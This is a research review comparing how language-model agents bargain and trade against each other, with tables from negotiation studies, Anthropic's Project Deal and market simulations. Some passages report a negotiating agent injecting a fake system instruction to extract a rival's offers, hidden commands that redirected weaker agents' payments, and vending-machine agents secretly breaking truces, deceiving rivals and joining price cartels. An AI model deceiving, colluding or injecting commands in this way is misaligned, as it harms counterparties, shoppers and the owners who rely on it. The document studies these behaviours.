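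If Zhang and colleagues had divided 5,000 games evenly among all pairs of 30 models, each pair would have played only about 11. That is enough to find an overall trend, but too few to tell whether one model does unusually well against another.

### A supply contract with hidden demand

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer, who resells goods at $60 each, and a seller, who makes them for $30 each. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (average sales of 80 units) or low (40 units). The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and each side's gain shrinks with every round. A well-chosen contract creates a surplus of roughly $2,200 when demand is high and $1,000 when it is low.

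Liang and Xu tested a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table shows the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Share of possible surplus | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
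| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

More capable models found better contracts but took longer to agree, and their advantage disappeared once losses from delay were counted. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, achieved 98.7% of the possible surplus before these losses but only 50.8% after them, less than any baseline model. The assumed losses were large, with one side losing 60% of its gain per round in some conditions, and Liang and Xu describe the measure that includes them as a stress test.

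The 19.2% figure comes almost entirely from two older models that don't reason before answering. Negotiations produced loss-making contracts 36.2% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the baseline model that does reason. In 79% of the loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales. This mistake is easier to make than selling below cost, because the buyer has to estimate sales from uncertain demand, while the seller only has to compare the payment with a known cost.

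### The company or the capability

Liang and Xu base their conclusion about companies partly on self-play, in which each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus in these negotiations.

| Company | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 37.9% | 41.9% | 39.8% | 40% |
| Google | 53.9% | 51.4% | 44.3% | 50% |
| Alibaba | 91.4% | 66.8% | 52.7% | 70% |

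Company accounts for about 64% of the variation among these nine shares, and tier for about 16%. But Alibaba's flagship and baseline models are 39 points apart, more than the 30 points between the Alibaba and OpenAI averages. Knowing that Alibaba made a model is therefore a poor guide to how it will divide the surplus.

Self-play also can't show which model would exploit another. When two copies of Qwen3-Max negotiate, a buyer's share of 91% could mean the model is a strong buyer or a weak seller. To find out, Liang and Xu paired the three flagships with one another and ran 240 negotiations for each assignment of roles. They also paired OpenAI's flagship with its mid-tier model. The table gives the first model's share of the surplus, partly calculated from the published averages.

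| First model | Second model | First model as buyer | First model as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.2 | 54.3% | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-Max | 79.0% | 38.8% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 40.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 64.8% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller among the flagships, keeping only 21.0% of the surplus against Gemini and 33.6% against GPT-5.2. But it was a good buyer. When Gemini was selling, Qwen3-Max got 61.2% of the surplus, compared with 43.0% for GPT-5.2. Against Gemini, Qwen3-Max was therefore the better choice for buying and GPT-5.2 for selling, so no single ranking of the three models is right for both roles.

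When the two roles are averaged, however, one number per model fits the results well. Gemini's share is 5.7 points above half against GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2's is 3.7 points above half against Qwen. Adding these gives 9.4 points for Gemini against Qwen, close to the actual 8.9. Liang and Xu argue that a model's bargaining advantage depends on its counterpart. In these three match-ups, most of that dependence comes from the roles, though three models are too few to generalize from.

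These results don't directly test whether a model's company or its capability matters more to the outcome, because every match between companies paired two flagships, which are in the same capability tier. The only match between tiers was between two OpenAI models. The more capable one did better in both roles, and its average advantage was about as large as Gemini's over Qwen.

Patience had a larger effect than either. In the matches between flagships, buyers averaged 81% of the surplus when delay was much more costly for the seller, and 46% when it was much more costly for the buyer. In the self-play negotiations described earlier, patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experimental design produced, but patience, tier, demand and who went first together explained only 15% of all the variation. Company was not among these four factors, so the 90% figure can't show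 whether company or capability matters more.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) compared models from different companies and of different strengths. The seller valued an item at 40 units and the buyer valued it at 60. Each of six models played 20 games per role against every model, including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1, although general benchmarks rank the two close together. This is evidence against relying on general benchmarks, but 20 games per role against each opponent is a small sample.

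*LLM Rationalis?* reports that negotiating ability does not improve at all with better models. It compares only four language models with human negotiators, so it could easily miss a trend that appears across 30 models.

### What instructions can do

An owner can also change an agent's results without changing the model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, and the final round covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The study appeared in *PNAS* in 2026.

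Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals. When a deal was reached, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents in the rental and employment negotiations, while dominant agents earned more.

Suppose the desk is worth $60 to its seller. A warm seller always sells it for $80, while a dominant one sells it for $90 but fails to reach a deal half the time. The warm seller gains an average of $20 per negotiation and the dominant one $15. A study that counts only completed deals would wrongly rank the dominant seller higher, because it gains $30 per sale. In negotiations over price alone, though, dominant agents captured more value even when Vaccaro and colleagues counted failed negotiations.

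These are correlations, and the entrants who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes four of the agents.

| Agent | What its instructions told it to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NegoMate | Analyse its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before negotiating | Won the competition |
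| Inject+Voss | Trick the other agent into listing its offers, from opening to final | Performed very well, especially at claiming value |
| Therapist 2.0 | Build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much as possible | Did well for itself and satisfied its counterparts |
| The Art of the Deal | Win by ruthless tactics, whatever others think | Struggled to claim value because others walked away |

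Inject+Voss sent a message that looked like a system instruction, with a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answer. This is exploitation in the ordinary sense, and it required a clever prompt rather than a more capable model. The trick may no longer work, since developers may have made agents harder to fool in this way.

Changing one number in an agent's instructions can affect its profit. In Liang and Xu's study, an owner whose gain shrank by 10% per round could tell the agent that it shrank by 30%. This false figure raised average profit for buyers by 278 units with GPT-4o-mini and 234 with GPT-5-mini (a unit is presumably a dollar). As sellers, all the models did best on average with the true figure, but when the real loss was 30%, seven of the nine did better if told it was only 10%. The best instruction therefore depends on the model, its role and the owner's real loss per round.

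### Knowing what the other side wants

A capable model might exploit another by working out what it wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested whether models can use such knowledge. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. The two sides weighted the terms differently, and some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A deal scored 0 if it was as bad for the agent as walking away and 1 if it was the agent's ideal deal.

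| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Failed negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The fall is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller benefited. If these scores cover only completed deals, the buyer's gain is also less certain, because counting each failed negotiation as zero would leave the buyer's average almost unchanged, at about 0.56, and lower the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31.

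The models' written reasoning correctly identified many of the other side's priorities, often early in the negotiation, but sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price. Ríos and colleagues also found that first offers strongly predicted final prices, with a correlation of 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet in self-play.

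Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. The team also repeated the main experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Because both sides always used the same model, the study doesn't show what a stronger model would do with the same information against a weaker one.

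*TERMS-Bench* (2026) finds a similar gap between knowledge and action across 13 models. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its opponent's type but captured only a middling share of the surplus. Smaller models struggled to use an opponent's type even when they were told it. The benchmark also shows why agreement rate is a poor measure of bargaining strength. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal in 99.9% of the negotiations where one was possible, but its surplus score was only 0.52, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6.

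A test of how well a model infers other people's wishes might therefore poorly predict how much it would take from them when bargaining.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents

Two groups can also create the same total surplus while bargaining very differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu et al., 2025), groups of three traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, moving it from the first to the second creates 70 cents of surplus, and the number of green chips the second gives in return determines how they split it.

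The groups consisted of people (216 in all), copies of a language model, or Bayesian agents written for this game. A Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values other players might have and removes those that conflict with the trades they accept or reject. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the version with three colours, groups of Bayesian agents achieved up to 80% of the possible surplus, compared with 62% for language models and 59% for people. GPT-4o did about as well as people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. As in Liar's Poker, the specialised program did better than the language models, but both language models date from 2024.

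People proposed trades that seemed fair, but other people often rejected them. GPT-4o made more generous offers, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. A generous agent loses little when everyone in its group is generous, but a Bayesian agent could take advantage of it. Qian and colleagues couldn't test this because they never mixed the groups.

### Do the studies really conflict?

The studies agree that more capable models get better deals than less capable ones from the same company. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better than smaller ones, GPT-5.2 took more than GPT-5-mini, and Anthropic's trial market, where only Claude models traded, showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also found that capability mattered across a wide range of models. Liang and Xu's contrary evidence comes from self-play, which can't show exploitation, and from matches between flagship models, which may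 have been too similar in capability to show an effect.

The two studies also measure capability differently. Zhang and colleagues used ratings that compare all models on one scale. Liang and Xu used each company's own tiers, and one company's flagship may be less capable than another's. Qwen3-Max's poor results as a seller contradict a general capability ranking only if that ranking puts it above the models that beat it.

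Differences in who had information could also explain some of the disagreement. In Liang and Xu's contracts, only the buyer knew demand, while in Zhu and colleagues' sales, only the seller knew the cost. A model that handles missing information well might therefore look like a strong seller in the first study and a strong buyer in the second.

The studies also use different baselines. When delay was much more costly for the buyer, buyers in Liang and Xu's self-play negotiations got 40% of the surplus, which is 10 percentage points below an even split but 27 above their equilibrium share of 13%. But every pairing of flagships faced the same mix of patience settings, so changing the baseline wouldn't change which flagship did best.

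To settle the question, researchers could take several models of different strengths from each of several companies and have them negotiate the same deals in both roles, with the same instructions. They could then fit

A's average share = ½ + b × (A's rating − B's rating) + c(A) − c(B),

where the ratings come from outside the experiment, b is the effect of capability and c is a number for each company. If b stayed clearly above zero, capability would matter even after accounting for company. The most informative matches would pair a lower-rated model from a company whose models bargain well with a higher-rated model from one whose models bargain badly.

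Liang and Xu's published tests imply that the split typically varies by about 20 points between negotiations of the same kind. With 240 negotiations in each role, researchers could reliably detect an average share that differs from half by about 3 points, which would be enough to detect gaps like those between the flagship models.

The fitted formula would also have to predict results for models left out of the fit. Company profiles have a disadvantage, because nobody can estimate c for a company until its models have bargained, and the wide range among Alibaba's models suggests that c may change with the next release. A chat rating is usually available before a model's first negotiation. Zhang and colleagues have data on more than 30 models, so they may be able to test predictions for left-out models without running new games.

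## Markets where agents trade with real stakes

Researchers invent the limits and budgets in most bargaining experiments. There is less evidence from markets with real goods or money. For language models, the best evidence comes from Project Deal, a one-week trial that Anthropic ran among its staff. Simpler programs have traded shares and set shop prices for much longer, and economists have measured some of the results.

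### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat platform, and their owners could not intervene.

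Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same employees. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. They learned which market was real only after answering a survey.

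The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models really did equally well.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
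| Price of the same item, as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The first estimate compares each person's results in the two mixed markets, so it can't simply reflect who had the most attractive goods. More deals aren't always better. For example, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

### Why the same-item estimates are stronger than the averages

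The two price estimates come from a formula fitted to all 782 deals in the four markets:

price = item's usual price + market adjustment + $2.68 × S − $2.45 × B.

S is 1 if the seller has Opus and 0 if the seller has Haiku, and B is defined the same way for the buyer. The market adjustment allows for differences between the four markets. Most of the information comes from 161 items that sold in at least two of them. If two Haiku agents would trade an item for $20, the formula gives these prices in the same market.

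| Seller | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | $20.00 |
| Opus | Haiku | $22.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | $17.55 |
| Opus | Opus | $20.23 |

Each owner gets a better price by switching to Opus, whichever model the other side uses. If both switch, the price barely changes.

The effects are about a fifth of the median price of $12, and 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. The average participant made about five deals in the real market, so a loss of $2.50 per deal would come to around $13 over the week. Weak buyers and weak sellers lost similar amounts, whereas in the simulated sales of Zhu and colleagues, weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers.

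Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This difference of $5.55 is more than twice the $2.45 in the formula, and much of it may come from differences in what the buyers bought. Suppose every mug sells for $10 and every lamp for $30, whichever agents negotiate. A group that buys half mugs and half lamps pays $20 on average, while a group that buys 30% mugs and 70% lamps pays $24. Opus may also do especially well against Haiku, which the formula doesn't allow for, but we can't distinguish that from a difference in goods using only the two averages.

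The same-item estimates also have a weakness, because chance decided who had which model but not which deals went through. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. For example, when selling one employee's lab-grown ruby, the Opus agent asked for $60, and several interested buyers bid the price up to $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Some of that $30 difference came from attracting rival buyers, which helps the owner but doesn't require taking advantage of a weaker agent.

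Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for this, the gain was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid an estimated $0.56 more, which was also not significant. These results are weaker evidence than the comparison of models because people chose their own instructions, so those who asked for friendly tactics may have differed in other ways from those who asked for aggressive ones.

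### Whether the losers noticed

Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 on a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. These averages could hide a difference between the models if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller. An agent that did well in both roles would then raise the ratings in one role and lower them in the other, and the effects would cancel out.

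In the survey, participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. A split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if people had no preference. A preference for Opus would have been significant at the 5% level only if at least 20 of the 28 had shared it. The survey therefore gives no clear sign that people noticed their disadvantage, but it was too small to rule out that some did.

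These participants could compare results from four markets, but a customer in an ordinary market sees only one and would find it harder to tell that a different agent could have got a better price.

### How far the result carries over

The real market used only Opus, so nobody lost money to a stronger agent. All trades between Opus and Haiku were hypothetical, although the goods and the owners' wishes were real.

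The market was also friendly. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and one told Claude he wanted his colleagues to see him as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Firms with more at stake might give their agents harsher instructions, which could widen the gap.

The trial supports the view that general capability matters, but it can't show which measure of capability is best, because any ranking that puts Opus above Haiku predicts the direction of the result equally well, whether it uses chat votes, benchmarks or size. Both models also came from one company, so the trial can't show whether the same holds between models from different companies.

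### Races between trading programs

Stock exchanges provide much more data on unequal automated agents. Suppose a trading firm's program is offering shares at £10.00 when public news raises their value to £10.02. The program tries to cancel its offer while other firms' programs try to buy at the old price. If a buyer's message reaches the exchange first, the buyer gains 2p per share at the seller's expense. This is called latency arbitrage. Everyone involved has the same information, so the outcome depends on speed.

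Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied high-frequency trading races using messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange. These messages show who lost each race as well as who won, because they include the failed attempts to trade or cancel that ordinary market data leave out.

In nine weeks of 2015 data, the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

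Six fast-trading firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against other firms' standing offers in races but supplied only about 42% of the offers taken, so on balance they were taking outdated offers from everyone else.

Speed also predicts profits more generally. Aquilina and colleagues cite research by Baron and others on Swedish data, which found that relatively faster trading firms earned significantly more. None of this research measured general ability, but a program can win a race that lasts a few microseconds without being able to do unrelated tasks such as writing essays or proving theorems.

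Such small differences in speed are valuable because exchanges process orders one at a time, so one firm wins each race even when all the firms have equally good technology. A frequent batch auction instead collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, which makes a lead of a few microseconds almost worthless. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of liquidity, roughly what they pay to trade immediately, by 17%. A change in the rules can therefore reduce what faster agents take without making slower agents faster.

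### Retailers that change prices at different speeds

Online retailers also differ in how quickly they change prices, but the slower ones don't necessarily lose. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) used frequent price records to study how pricing technology affects competition among the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly.

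The fastest retailers responded quickly when slower ones changed their prices. For the same medicines, the retailer that changed prices daily charged 10% more than the fastest one, and those that changed them weekly charged about 30% more.

Brown and MacKay explain this with a model of competition. A slow retailer that cuts its price knows that a fast rival will soon respond, so the cut will win few customers. It therefore has less reason to compete on price. The fast retailer can charge slightly less than its slow rival, win more business and still charge more than it would if both set prices at the same time.

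In Brown and MacKay's model, the faster firm makes a higher profit than the slower one, though they calculated this gap and did not observe it in the retailers' accounts. The slower firm can also earn more than it would if both had the same technology, because both charge higher prices. In their simulation of the five retailers, unequal pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus (the benefit shoppers get beyond what they pay) by 4%. Shoppers bear the cost, so comparing only the two firms' profits could wrongly suggest that the faster firm is exploiting the slower one.

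### Speed and manipulation in a simulated market

Language models may, through their own behavior, give faster agents an advantage. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, with invented customers, restaurants and contractors. Customers' agents search for businesses, talk to the businesses' agents and pay for orders.

Depending on the model and the market, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smaller in some cases. For example, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. The fastest responders benefited because customers' agents failed to wait and compare offers, whereas on a stock exchange the rules themselves reward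 the fastest firm.

These agents also did worse when given more options. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit from their purchases fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o (the oldest of the three models), 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

General capability was a better guide to which agents resisted manipulation. Bansal and colleagues added false awards, invented reviews or disguised commands to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and the disguised commands often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Qwen3-14B made few payments to dishonest businesses, but largely because it was bad at paying anyone, so a measure that counts only money lost to dishonest businesses would make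 it look safe.

### Broken truces between simulated vending machines

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark from Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business alone for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run rival machines and compete to make the most money.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both competitors. This is a clear example, though a simulated one, of one model exploiting another's trust. Breaking any truce meant to keep prices high would also have helped shoppers.

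Opus 5, the most ruthless model, paid only $8.54 in customer refunds over six Arena runs but finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which paid $655.

A newer model may also take less from others because it is less willing to deceive them. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessors both alone and in the Arena. Andon Labs had caught several earlier models deceiving others but found no deception by Opus 4.8, although it still joined price cartels. Developers' choices about how a model should behave could therefore affect exploitation as much as the model's ability does. The Arena also encouraged models to misbehave unusually strongly. TechRepublic notes that models could report problems to management, but every report got the same automatic reply and nobody acted on any of them.

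### Negotiating agents already in use

MIT Sloan reports that Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. It doesn't say how much the agents save, how much suppliers lose, or whether the suppliers use agents too. None of the studies discussed here documents a language model in commercial use exploiting another agent and causing that agent's owner a real loss. The races between trading programs are much better evidence of deployed agents profiting from slower ones.

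A company would find it hard to tell from a single contract whether a stronger agent would have negotiated better terms. Anthropic could estimate the cost of a weaker agent because the same goods sold in several markets with different models, but a supplier who signs one contract has nothing to compare it with. A large buyer could randomly assign stronger and weaker agents to similar contracts and compare the terms. Suppliers would find this harder because each may negotiate only a few contracts a year.
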